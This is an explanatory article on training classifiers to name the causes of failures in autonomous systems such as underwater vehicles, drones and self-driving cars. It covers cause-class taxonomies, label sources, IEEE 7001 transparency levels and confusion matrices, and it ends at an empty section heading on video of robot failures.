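# Explaining the failures of autonomous systems with learned cause classes: what operators can and cannot learn

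## Autonomous systems, their operators and the questions asked after a failure

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses its own actions during a task. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and underwater survey vehicles. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, also include software such as chatbots and loan recommenders, because they require only that a system can make decisions in response to some input, with more or less human intervention.

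When an autonomous system fails, the operator who supervises it must work out why and decide what to do. One way to help is to train a model on past failures to assign each new failure to one cause in a fixed list. Software then turns the result into a plain sentence for the operator.

Operators often have little information to work with. Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, maps the seafloor at depths of up to 6,000 metres with no cable to the ship. *AUV Sentry on NA165* (Zaccaria, 2024) quotes Christopher Thierauf, a research engineer on the team, on having to debug "with limited information from tiny acoustic packets". On one dive below 5,000 metres, the team knew where the vehicle was but received none of its text updates. They concluded that the depth was delaying the messages.

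Telemetry, the measurements and status messages that a system records or sends, is hard to interpret. In December, Rutgers (2025) posted a log from the underwater glider Redwing. Among many other readings, it includes an estimate of one component of the water's velocity (about 0.25 metres per second, some 18 minutes old), an abort code for a device error, and the line "The thruster device driver returned an error." A log from a second glider, which Rutgers (2026) posted in August, has the same abort code, but the error is from the GPS driver instead of the thruster driver. A line like this points to a component but doesn't show whether, for example, weed had jammed the propeller, a cable had worked loose or the driver software had crashed.

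A failure here means any departure from the planned task, whether or not the whole mission is lost. *Machine Learning for Triaging Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, 2018), a patent application for Uber, uses the word more broadly, for collisions, near misses and moments when a human had to take the wheel. It also counts a manoeuvre that only made a passenger uncomfortable, even if every part of the car worked as designed.

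A system's decision logic is the set of rules, or the learned computation, that it uses to choose its actions. It may be as simple as an instruction to surface after half an hour without a position fix, or as opaque as a large neural network.

### From telemetry to a sentence

Suppose that an underwater vehicle sets out to survey a patch of seabed in long parallel lines and comes to the surface halfway through. The engineers who built its explanation software gave it a list of four causes:

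- a strong current, which pushes the vehicle off its line or holds it back;
- a thruster fault, which leaves it with too little thrust;
- a position-sensor fault, which makes its estimate of where it is wrong;
- an error in the mission plan, such as a survey line too long for the time allowed.

The software first collects telemetry from the minutes before the vehicle surfaced: depth, heading, speed, position fixes, and the thruster's temperature, voltage and electric current. It condenses these into a few informative quantities, such as the difference between the vehicle's speed through the water and its speed over the seabed. It then passes those quantities to a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples, here past failures with recorded causes, to assign a new case to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier gives each of four possible causes a number between 0 and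 1, and the numbers add up to 1. In an invented example, it gives 0.62 for a thruster fault, 0.21 for a strong current, 0.12 for a position-sensor fault and 0.05 for an error in the plan.

In the last step, a simple program picks the cause with the highest number and inserts it into a template sentence: "The vehicle probably surfaced because of a thruster fault." An operator who reads only this sentence does not learn that a strong current had the second-highest number.

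The four causes are hard to tell apart from the surface. A vehicle with a weak thruster and a healthy vehicle in a strong current both move slowly along the seabed, and a faulty position sensor can make a vehicle that is on course appear to be drifting. Thruster faults are reasonable to suspect in any case. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) lists wear, marine growth, corrosion and tangled debris among the reasons thrusters lose thrust. Normal behaviour can also hide a fault. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) simulated a weight that slips forward inside a vehicle and tips its nose down. The change is obvious during level cruising, but a dive partly masks it because the nose is supposed to point down.

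The classifier is separate from the vehicle's decision logic, which gave the command to surface before the classifier processed the telemetry to find a cause for the failure. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, also built a working system that uses a classifier to turn vehicle states into sentences, but their classifier predicts which of six behaviours a marine vehicle is carrying out. It stands in for decision logic that the explanation software cannot inspect.

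### Six questions

The operator on the ship now has a vehicle bobbing on the surface, half a survey and one sentence. There are six things the operator may want to know:

1. What happened?
2. What caused it?
3. How sure is that?
4. What should I do now?
5. Will it happen again?
6. Why did the system decide as it did?

It is easy to confuse the question of what happened with the question of what caused it. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a remotely operated vehicle with a simulated copy receiving the same commands, and uses a language model to describe any mismatch. With no earlier cases on file, the model reports only what happened, for example that the heading is 35 degrees and should be 2. Once an operator has traced a similar mismatch to magnetic interference and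 the system has stored the case, the model's next report also proposes a cause by adding that the pattern fits magnetic interference. The operator makes the final diagnosis, and so needs some idea of how far to trust the proposal. If the survey team spends a day of ship time replacing a working thruster when the current was the cause, the vehicle may go back into the same current and surface again.

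Knowing the cause of a failure is not always enough to decide what to do about it. Halba and colleagues tested this by asking four language models to diagnose the shifted weight and to choose between continuing the mission and aborting it, and scored the two answers separately over 480 simulated trials. The right choice depended on the size of the shift, because the vehicle's fins could correct a shift of 5 millimetres but not one of 5 centimetres. GPT-5.5, the best of the four at diagnosis, put the shifted weight among its top three suspects in 85 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on how much engineering guidance the prompt contained, but it chose to abort in only 33 per cent of trials in which the large shift occurred during a dive. Gemma 4, a much smaller model, had the weight in its top three in 30 to 42 per cent of trials and aborted every time, even when the shift was small and it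 should have continued. The experiment covers only one kind of fault in a simulator, but it shows that doing well on the second question does not guarantee doing well on the fourth.

The fifth question concerns later missions. To stop messages from going missing again, the Sentry team changed the settings of the acoustic positioning system to suit greater depths, and the problem did not recur on the following dives. That is fairly good evidence for their diagnosis, though a change in conditions between dives could have had the same effect. For self-driving cars, Zhou proposes sending a second vehicle to the place where the first one failed and comparing the two classifications, which helps to distinguish a defect in one car from a weakness of the whole fleet.

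The sixth question concerns the decision logic. The vehicle could have responded to its weak thruster by carrying on more slowly or skipping the remaining lines, but something in its decision logic ruled those options out, and it surfaced. Operators ask about this because their own understanding of what the machine is doing can be wrong. In *Identifying Critical Contextual Design Cues Through a Machine Learning Approach*, Cummings and Stimpson (2019) describe the resulting problem, known as mode confusion, in which the operator responds to the automation as if it were in a different state. They report cases in anaesthesia, commercial aviation and military weapons systems, and among Tesla drivers who did not understand that the car was prompting them to put their hands back on the wheel. Gavriilidis and colleagues designed their explanations around questions of this kind, including "Why did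 you do that?" and "What if?". The second asks how the vehicle would have acted if its state had been different.

### Where the approach comes from

The oldest root of this work is engineering fault diagnosis. Its classical methods compare a mathematical model's predictions of the vehicle's behaviour with sensor measurements, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Dearden and Ernits (2013), in *Automated Fault Diagnosis for an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, ran one such diagnosis system, Livingstone 2, aboard the underwater vehicle Autosub 6000, because self-diagnosis is very useful when an operator can barely communicate with the vehicle. Others treated diagnosis as classification. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019), a summary of a marine-robotics research programme, describes a classifier for thruster faults that used temperature, voltage and electric-current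 readings. Its training data came from a test system that could imitate a failing thruster.

Experts did all this work for other experts. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) gives "localization mismatch with odometry" as a typical diagnosis. This means that the robot's estimate of its position does not match the distance its motion sensors have measured. The diagnosis is of little use to anyone who does not already know what it means.

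Uber's patent application, filed in March 2017 and published in September 2018, brought learned cause classes to self-driving cars. Until then, as Zhou describes the practice, a human reviewer replayed the data recorded around each failure, looked at a map, perhaps simulated what the car would have done had nobody taken over, and then noted which part of the system was responsible. Reviewers were expensive and did not always agree. Zhou proposed using their accumulated labels to train a classifier, for instance a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs the software combines). Software would extract several dozen quantities from each log, including brake torque, wheel angle, whether the map was valid and whether the wipers were on. The classifier would use these to assign the failure to perception, prediction, motion planning, localization, hardware and firmware, or "other",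 and could give a probability for each class. Cases with a low probability could be marked "unknown" and sent to a human, and the rest could go to the team developing the part named.

Zhou asserts that such a classifier can be more consistent and more accurate than the reviewers. The gain in consistency is easy to believe, since one model replaces many people, but the gain in accuracy is harder to believe because the model learns from the reviewers' own labels. Showing that it is more accurate than they are would require a better record of the true causes. The classes follow the boundaries between engineering teams because the scheme was meant to send each failure to the right team. Zhou does mention showing a passenger several candidate classes to choose from, but someone sitting in a stopped car would learn little from a class such as "motion planning".

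From about 2020, researchers began explaining failures to people without technical training. Das and colleagues trained a model to explain a household robot's failures in everyday language, so that a person nearby could help. More recent work uses large language models. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), one language model writes an explanation for each failure directly from raw recordings, and another derives a list of causes by sorting the explanations into recurring types. Halba and colleagues use a language model for the whole diagnosis, without a trained fault classifier. A fixed list with a classifier still has the practical advantage that engineers can check every possible answer before the vehicle goes into the water.

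### Different recipients, different detail

An explanation that suits a development team may be useless to a passenger, and IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has written this into a standard. IEEE developed the standard as P7001 and published it as 7001-2021 in March 2022. Its general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

The standard separates five groups of recipients: users, the general public and bystanders, the bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it sets levels of transparency, from 0 for none up to 5. Each level is a test that a system either passes or fails. The following abbreviated versions for robots come from Winfield and colleagues, who described the draft in 2021.

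| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
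| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another. The users' levels do not, so a designer can offer the interactive version without the manual.

Operators have no separate row among the five groups. Winfield and colleagues list them with designers and manufacturers as people who apply the standard, but in their worked example of a hospital cleaning robot, operators appear as users, with a manual and an interactive guide. The engineer on the survey ship fits both columns of the table, as a user who needs a quick answer while the vehicle is in the water and as an investigator who opens the logs once it is back on deck.

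For investigators, the demanding step is from level 3, which covers a system's decisions, to level 4, which covers the reasons for them, because it requires access to the internal processes of the robot's control system. In *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the IEEE Standards Association complains that the simple event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but never why. But Winfield and colleagues report that members of the working group disagreed over whether a system should supply an explanation or only the log. An explanation is the system's own interpretation, and it can introduce errors and biases that are not in the raw log.

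## What a cause class is and who decides the list

A cause class is one entry in a fixed list of causes to which a person or a classifier can assign a failure. Each class has a name and a rule for which failures belong under it. One class on the survey vehicle's list is "thruster fault", and its rule might be that a thruster gave less thrust than the vehicle commanded. Under that rule, a loss of thrust caused by weed around the propeller counts as a thruster fault. If the rule instead required a broken part inside the thruster, the same failure would belong in another class or in none.

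A cause is easy to mix up with a symptom, an effect or a remedy. Suppose that weed has jammed the propeller and the vehicle has surfaced early:

- A symptom is evidence of the failure, such as a high electric current in the thruster motor and a low speed over the seabed.
- An effect is what the failure did to the mission, which here left half the seabed unsurveyed.
- A remedy is what someone does about it, such as clearing the weed.

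None of these corresponds to a single cause. A strong current can also cause low speed over the seabed, and an operator would recover the vehicle whether the propeller had jammed or the battery was flat.

Official lists of causes can include events that are sometimes effects. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025), a form for reporting failures of self-driving cars, lists nine "underlying causes", including collisions. A collision can cause a failure, for instance by knocking a sensor out of line so that the car can no longer drive itself. But it can also result from a software issue, which is another entry on the same form.

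*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), a paper on drones, defines a fault as a defect in some property of the system, an anomaly as a deviation from expected behaviour, and a failure as the resulting loss of function. By these definitions, if a drone's position estimate drifts for a while but the drone lands safely, it has had an anomaly but not a failure. A fault could serve as a cause class, but an anomaly is closer to a symptom.

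### What a list takes for granted

Anyone who trains an ordinary classifier on a list of causes assumes that the list is complete, that its classes do not overlap, and that each failure has one cause.

UAV-SEAD shows how hard it can be to tell whether a list of cause classes is complete. The dataset contains logs from 1,396 real drone flights, about 52 hours and mostly indoors, in which the anomalies occurred naturally. Kabaoglu and Sariel sort the anomalies into four classes: mechanical and electrical, external position (supplied to the autopilot by cameras, laser scanners or similar equipment), global position (mostly GPS) and altitude. Experts found 900 of the flights normal. In another 141, more than a quarter of the flights that were not normal, they saw abnormal behaviour but could not assign it to a class because the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous. Some of the 141 may have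 had a cause that is missing from the list, and others a listed cause that left too little trace. Adding classes would help only with the missing causes. A classifier that has to choose among the four would assign each of these flights to one of them anyway, which is a problem for its probabilities.

The same dataset shows how classes can overlap. A payload mounted off-centre causes a mechanical problem by shifting a drone's centre of mass, and an electrical one by making the motors on one side work harder and draw more current. Kabaoglu and Sariel put mechanical and electrical anomalies in a single class because the two behave alike and show up in the same measurements. This removes the overlap, but a technician can't tell from the combined label whether to check the screws or the battery first.

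The assumption of a single cause is the hardest to defend, because better rules cannot make it true. A survey vehicle with a slightly weak thruster might run into a moderately strong current. It could cope with either problem alone, but with both it falls behind and surfaces. Either label, "thruster fault" or "strong current", would be true but incomplete. The California form instead instructs companies to "enter all underlying causes that apply". This is more accurate, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

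### Four causes for 445 dives

The largest study of this kind for underwater vehicles is about Sentry, the vehicle whose messages went missing below 5,000 metres. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz built a taxonomy of failures from Sentry's dive reports. Each report has a narrative paragraph where the operators describe the goals of the dive, what they expected the vehicle to do, what it did, and why the dive ended. The dataset runs from dive 300 to dive 750 and covers about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres.

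The failure events that Thierauf and Scheutz count include problems from which the vehicle or its operators recovered. Of 445 reviewed dives, 192 (43 per cent) had at least one failure event, but only 24 (about 5 per cent) ended in an abort. In the other 168, Sentry completed its mission despite a departure from the plan. So most of the failures that an explanation would have to cover are not disasters, and the operators have time to think about them before the next dive.

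The taxonomy describes each failure along three dimensions.

Cause has four values. Hardware covers mechanical and electrical failures, such as a flooded sensor. Software covers crashes, components that stop exchanging information, and control software that runs as written but steers badly. Environment covers currents, weather and contact with the seabed. Human covers planning mistakes, such as entering the wrong points for a survey, and schedule changes that leave too little time for the dive.

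Condition relates the failure to some state of the vehicle or its surroundings. It records whether the failure was constant or intermittent, whether it came before, during or after that state, and whether the state caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a sensor that always stops working in the middle of a dive. Depth seems to be the cause, but a setting that switches the sensor off after a fixed time would produce the same pattern, and correcting the setting is much cheaper than replacing the sensor. They concede that written reports rarely distinguish correlation from cause, which generally requires access to the vehicle while it is running.

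Effect describes what happened to the task. An abortive effect ends the mission. A deviative effect is a behaviour that does not have the expected result, such as a missed target or a wandering track. A degradative effect has no visible consequence yet but may have one later, as when a badly tuned controller puts extra strain on the hardware.

Separating cause from effect is useful because a weak thruster might have any of the three effects, depending on how weak it is and how much of the survey remains. Thierauf and Scheutz did not include a separate dimension for remedies. An earlier taxonomy of robot failures recorded whether a person could repair the robot in the field, but they judged this unsuitable for a machine nobody can reach.

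Hardware was the most common cause in the Sentry data, though none of the four causes accounted for a majority. Thierauf and Scheutz publish counts for dive outcomes but not for causes, so it is unclear how much more common hardware was than the others.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the reports by reading each narrative and answering a fixed set of questions about it. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 categorisations (68 per cent), and the researchers settled the other 123 themselves. When the models disagreed about whether a dive had failed, GPT-4o always classified it as a failure and Claude as a success with a problem along the way. The researchers counted these dives as failure events, in keeping with their broad definition.

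An agreement of 68 per cent is modest, probably in part because the prompt gave no rule for borderline cases. The instruction for the first cause was "Return HARDWARE if the failure is due to a hardware condition", and the instructions for the other three similarly repeat the name of the class. People reviewed the answers where the models differed, so a wrong answer that both models agreed on could stay in the data.

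### One dive, three labels

Sentry's 510th dive shows how much depends on such a rule. The vehicle was meant to survey the chemistry of a site called Cathedral Hill along parallel lines 25 metres apart, starting 5 metres above the bottom and rising in 5-metre steps to 40. For this survey it carried a methane sensor on the outside, attached to the fitting for its recovery hook. The sensor stuck out on one side, and the uneven drag made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry completed all the planned altitudes and came back on time, but its tracks wandered considerably.

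The effect is plainly deviative. The cause is much less clear, and three of the four labels are defensible.

Hardware is perhaps the most obvious label. The sensor on the hull produced the drag, and without it Sentry would have flown straight. An operator who accepts this label would move the sensor or balance it with something of similar shape on the other side. But an operator who sees only the word "hardware" might also look for a broken part, even though nothing was broken.

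The failure could be classed as human error because somebody decided to mount the sensor there and then planned a survey at a speed the vehicle could not manage with it. Given this label, the team would look at its preparation. It might add a planning check that requires a short handling test or a lower speed limit whenever new equipment is mounted on the outside of the vehicle.

Software is also a defensible label, because Thierauf and Scheutz include poorly tuned control in that class. The controller is meant to hold the vehicle on its line, and it did not compensate for a steady sideways pull. The response would be to retune the controller for the new load, although no tuning will help if the drag exceeds what the thrusters can counter.

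Environment is the weakest candidate. Drag does come from the water, but the water at Cathedral Hill was not doing anything unusual.

The team responded by keeping the following surveys at or below 0.6 metres per second. This is a planning measure, but it would have made sense whichever label they had chosen. It follows more directly from the condition, "during travel above 0.6 metres per second", than from any of the causes. For this dive, the condition would have been more useful to an operator than the class.

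### Lists for self-driving cars

From 2014 California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are moments when a car leaves autonomous mode because its software gives up control or the test driver takes over. The state gave them no list of causes, so each company used its own words. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, collected the reports from 2014 to 2020. The descriptions include "Planner not ready", "Follower Output Invalid" and "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", the last of which gives the driver's reason for acting but no cause.

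Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the reports from 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation. They derived seven categories and 38 finer attributes from the descriptions. They call the attributes functional insufficiencies, meaning ways in which the car fell short, and not root causes. A typical attribute, "inaccurate object detection", could result from a dirty camera, glare or a gap in the training data, and the reports rarely contain enough detail to tell which. Even a careful list can contain overlaps, as with "lane detection issue", which appears under both localization and perception.

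The table sets these lists side by side.

| List | Classes | Who assigns them | Per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierauf and Scheutz | Hardware; software; environment; human | Two language models, then the authors where the models differ | One |
| Kabaoglu and Sariel | Mechanical and electrical; external position; global position; altitude | Experts who inspect flight logs | One or more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perception; localization and mapping; planning; control; general system; test driver; other drivers and vehicles; environment; other | Student workers, whose labels train a model | One for each cause in the description |
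| Khan and colleagues | Localization; perception; prediction; planning; control; system; factors outside the driving system | Researchers who read the descriptions | One |
| California DMV | Software; hardware; other road users; weather; road surface or traffic; construction; loss of communication; other emergencies; collisions | The company | All that apply |

The choice of list affects the apparent share of each cause. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues review attributed 12 per cent of disengagements between 2014 and 2018 to the environment and other road users. Khan and colleagues attribute about 1 per cent to anything outside the driving system. The years and companies differ, which may explain part of the gap. But Khan and colleagues also put 24 per cent of the reports in a class for cars that misjudged what another road user would do. When another driver cuts in sharply, the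 disengagement could go in that class or in one for the other driver's behaviour.

Companies' wording also affects how failures are classified. In 2023, 95 per cent of Motional's reports fell under "system", while 60 per cent of Apple's fell under "prediction", up from 25 per cent the year before. The cars may have failed in different ways, but the safety drivers wrote their descriptions in response to prompts from their companies. Khan and colleagues noticed that these prompts changed between the two years, and a change in prompts can make a class grow.

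California has since replaced these reports. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". New rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reports. A company testing with a driver on board now reports only takeovers made in response to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably, not purely precautionary ones.

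Deciding what counts as a failure comes before choosing a class for it. Khan and colleagues note that under the old rules, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver and left out the cases that would have ended harmlessly. The California DMV's new rule requires companies to report a failure whatever a simulation predicts, and to describe it in a way that a non-technical person can understand.

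The new list on the California form suits a regulator. It groups errors of perception, prediction and planning under "software issue", so readers can tell them apart only from the accompanying description. Zhou's scheme for routing failures to Uber's engineering teams depended on those distinctions.

### What a label means depends on where it came from

Researchers mainly obtain labelled failures by causing the failures themselves, asking people to judge failures that happened naturally, or having a language model read what somebody wrote about the failures.

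When researchers deliberately inject a fault, they know what it is, so their label for it is about the best evidence of a cause available. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe several drone datasets made this way. ALFA, the most widely used, has 47 flights of fixed-wing aircraft, 23 with a complete engine failure and 24 with a faulty actuator, and it records the type and time of each fault. But the experimenters also decide which faults exist and how common they are. Nearly half the flights in ALFA lose their engine, which doesn't reflect how often engines fail in ordinary flying. Much of the data is also simulated. RflyMAD, a far larger collection, has 5,629 cases, of which 497 are real flights and the rest simulations. A list built this way can contain only faults that someone thought of, even when researchers work systematically from a fault tree (a diagram of the ways a task can go wrong), as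 Das and colleagues did.

An expert's label on a natural failure means that the records looked to the expert like a case of that class. The experts who labelled UAV-SEAD had no trusted instrument to check their judgement against, because any of the drone's sensors might have been faulty, so they looked for physical contradictions. They labelled one flight mechanical and electrical because the drone was losing height while its thrust was increasing and its motors were at their limit. Such data contains realistic failures, but its labels can be wrong because experts can misjudge the cause.

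Labels on written reports are a further step removed from the machine. Zhang and colleagues had three student workers mark the causes in the disengagement descriptions, and the measures of annotation quality were above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. These scores are good evidence that the students read the descriptions in the same way, but they don't measure whether the company was right about what caused the disengagements.

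A language model that labels reports has the same limitation. Khan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro labelled examples from 2022 and had it categorise the reports from 2023. In the best set-up, it matched the researchers' own categories for 95 per cent of the reports but only 78 per cent of the distinct descriptions. The two figures differ because companies reuse phrases. The 6,562 reports from 2023 contain only about 300 different descriptions, so labelling one common phrase correctly may count as hundreds of correct reports. The 78 per cent figure is the better guide to how the model would handle a new kind of failure, because somebody is likely to describe it in new words.

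The meaning of a cause class depends on how the training data was labeled. For a classifier trained on injected faults, "thruster fault" means that the telemetry resembles cases in which an engineer disabled a thruster, but for one trained on dive reports, it means that the telemetry resembles cases that someone on the ship attributed to a thruster fault.

### The first error or the last visible one

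Many failures involve a chain of errors. For example, a self-driving car's cameras miss a cyclist, so the planner chooses a path too close to the cyclist, and the driver feels the car steer the wrong way and takes over. The first error is in perception and the last visible one is in the steering. A list of causes does not determine which error the label should describe, so whoever writes the labeling rules has to decide.

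In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied software agents, built on language models, that carry out long technical tasks. They attributed each failure to the problem that first blocked progress, not to its later consequences. If an agent picks the wrong target early on and then fails repeatedly because of it, the cause is the early mistake. They also allowed a failure to have several root causes. Two annotators worked independently, and their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over nine causes, kappa was 0.71 on a trial set of 60 failures and 0.65 on the full set. This agreement is reasonable but far from perfect, even with complete records of what each agent did.

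UAV-SEAD mostly follows the opposite convention, because Kabaoglu and Sariel define an anomaly by where it appears in the drone's estimated state, whatever its root cause. In one of their examples, a drone's estimated sideways position drifts and then jumps back to zero, although the drone has hardly tilted. They label this "external position", but they think the cause was probably a badly tuned filter, the software that combines all the sensor readings into one estimate. An operator who knew only the label might clean a camera instead of checking the filter's settings.

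The source of a failure report can also influence which error gets the label. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, control errors account for about 30 per cent of the causes when the test driver took over, but only 4 per cent when the car's system handed over. The shares for planning errors are 18 and 44 per cent. Drivers may be reporting what they could feel, while the software may be reporting whichever component raised the alarm. The two groups of failures may also have been different, since a car can hand over only when it detects a problem.

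The search for a first error has no natural stopping point. On Sentry's 510th dive, the tracks wandered because drag overwhelmed the controller. The drag came from the position of a sensor, which someone had decided to put there, and one could go on to ask why nobody tested the arrangement. A workable rule is to stop at the earliest cause that the recipient of the explanation can change. For the operator on the ship, that is the speed of the next survey, and for the engineers ashore, it is the position of the sensor.

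## How a model learns to name the cause of a failure

The procedure for training a cause classifier is much the same for a drone, an underwater vehicle or a household robot. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a six-rotor drone, where the model must identify which propeller is damaged and how badly.

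### The training procedure

The first step is to collect examples of failures. Sarker and colleagues made their own by cutting 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent off the blades of one propeller at a time and flying the drone over an open field in calm weather. Some flights were short hovers, and others were full routes with a climb, a cruise and a landing. The drone had six rotors, so the four amounts of damage gave 24 kinds of fault. They also flew it with intact propellers to record healthy cases.

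Recordings are too long to classify whole, so the next step is to cut them into time windows. The drone's windows are ten seconds long, with ten readings per second. That is long enough to detect a broken propeller, which affects the flight immediately and continuously, but it would be too short to show much of the drift in a position sensor that drifts slowly over an hour.

Engineers must then turn each reading into a set of features, the quantities that the model receives as input. Sarker and colleagues used 18 features, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, plus the speeds of the six rotors. The drone's components record at different rates, so software aligned the readings in time. It then rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. Each window became a table of 100 rows and 18 columns. Engineers could condense the table into a few informative quantities by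 hand, but a neural network can pick out useful patterns from the table itself.

Every window also needs a label. For the drone, the label is six numbers, which give the percentage of blade missing from each rotor.

Fitting the model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs agree with the labels. A typical cause classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. In the invented example of the survey vehicle, the classifier gave 0.62 to a thruster fault and 0.21 to a strong current. The penalty is about 0.48 if the thruster was at fault and about 1.56 if the current was the cause. The training program changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers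 the average penalty, and repeats this many times. The drone model estimates amounts of damage instead of choosing a class, so its penalty is the squared difference between the estimated and true percentages. Its training made 300 passes through the data.

The last step is to test the model on examples it did not see in training. The drone model's estimate for each rotor was within one percentage point of the true damage in more than 99 per cent of test windows. Its estimates were that close for all six rotors at once in 96.4 per cent of windows.

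These figures probably overstate performance. Sarker and colleagues assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, so windows from the same flight could end up in both. Position is one of the features, so a network could score well partly by recognising the flight. Holding back whole flights for testing would be stricter, and testing on another drone or in worse weather would be stricter still. The researchers call for tests on faults absent from the training data, such as a blade with 30 per cent missing.

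### Reading a confusion matrix

Unlike a single accuracy figure, a confusion matrix shows which causes a classifier mixes up. It counts how often the classifier gave each label to each true cause. The matrix below is for an invented test of the survey vehicle's classifier on 200 failures. Each row is a true cause, and each column is the label the classifier chose.

| True cause | Thruster fault | Strong current | Position-sensor fault | Error in the plan |
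|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster fault | 43 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Strong current | 15 | 42 | 2 | 1 |
| Position-sensor fault | 3 | 4 | 31 | 2 |
| Error in the plan | 2 | 3 | 1 | 34 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and add up to 150, so the accuracy is 75 per cent. More than half of the 50 errors are confusions between a thruster fault and a strong current, which could send a healthy thruster to the workshop.

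The first row shows that the classifier recognised 43 of the 60 thruster faults, or 72 per cent. The first column shows that it chose "thruster fault" 63 times and was right 43 times, or 68 per cent. An operator who reads "The vehicle probably surfaced because of a thruster fault" needs the 68 per cent figure.

The column figure depends on how common each cause is. This test has as many strong currents as thruster faults. If currents were ten times as common at sea and everything else stayed the same, the classifier would label 150 failures caused by currents as "thruster fault", and that label would be right only about 22 per cent of the time. The classifier would be no worse at telling the causes apart, but there would be many more currents for it to mislabel. Datasets of injected faults are therefore a poor guide to this figure.

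Simulated faults bring a further problem, because a simulator leaves out much of what real sensors record, such as vibration, gusts and electrical noise. A classifier can come to rely on patterns that only the simulator produces. Sarker and colleagues review an earlier propeller-fault classifier by Tong and colleagues that located the damaged rotor in over 99 per cent of simulated cases but in only 76.3 per cent of real indoor flights. The drop was smaller for a drone-fault classifier by Sadhu and colleagues, from 93–99 per cent in simulation to 85–88 per cent in experiments.

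### Six causes in a simulated kitchen

In 2021, Das and colleagues published an early worked example in which a simulated household robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter.

A fault tree lists the possible causes of failure under each kind of action that can fail. If the robot fails to detect an object, the object may be absent or hidden behind something else. If the robot can't plan an arm movement, the object may be too far away or too close to other objects. A controller error can stop the robot from driving where it should. The tree has six causes in all, each with one remedy that a person could carry out. The robot's status messages already show which action failed, so the model only has to identify the cause.

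The data came from 72 simulations, 60 in the kitchen and 12 in an office with different objects and furniture. Each simulation ended with the robot retrying the failed action for ten time steps, and the researchers attached an explanation to every step. This produced 720 labelled error steps from only 72 separate failures. They also described 1,380 error-free steps with phrases such as "robot moving to dining table".

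Das and colleagues used an encoder-decoder, a neural network in two parts, instead of a classifier with a template. The encoder reads the names of the objects near the robot and condenses them into a list of numbers. The program adds measurements to this list, including the robot's distance from the target object, the distances between that object and its neighbours, and the status of each action. The decoder then writes the explanation one word at a time, picking the most probable next word given the measurements and the words so far, until it produces an end-of-sentence marker. A typical explanation is that the robot finished scanning the objects in front of it but could not find the target, which was hidden from view.

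The test used ten versions of the model, each trained on 48 of the kitchen simulations. All the steps of any one simulation were kept together, which avoids the overlap between training and test data that weakens the drone result. Each version then explained the failures in the office, which was not in its training data. An explanation counted as correct only if it matched the reference word for word, and on average 81.81 per cent did.

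That is a good result for so little training data. Exact matching is also a strict standard, though less strict than it seems, because the model had learned from a few set phrases and was in effect choosing among them. The bigger weakness is that the office contained only twelve failures, two for each cause. Ten versions of the model were tested on the same twelve, so their average score gives little evidence of how the model would do in a third room. The office was also simulated, so the test does not show whether the model would work on a physical robot.

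The confusion matrix shows that the model could identify a failure to plan an arm movement but was poor at distinguishing "object too far away" from "object too close to others". These two causes need different fixes. If the milk carton is out of reach but the explanation given is crowding, a helper will clear away the cups around it and the arm still won't reach. A helper who is told that a crowded carton is too far away will move it towards the robot. That may solve the problem by accident if the carton ends up in an open space, but not if the helper slides the whole group of objects forward. The model also sometimes gave one of these two explanations for a controller error, which rearranging the table would not fix.

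Das and colleagues suspect that more training data would reduce these confusions, but it would not help with a cause missing from the tree. They gave every simulated failure exactly one of the six causes and left unknown errors to future work.

### Models trained on video of robot failures

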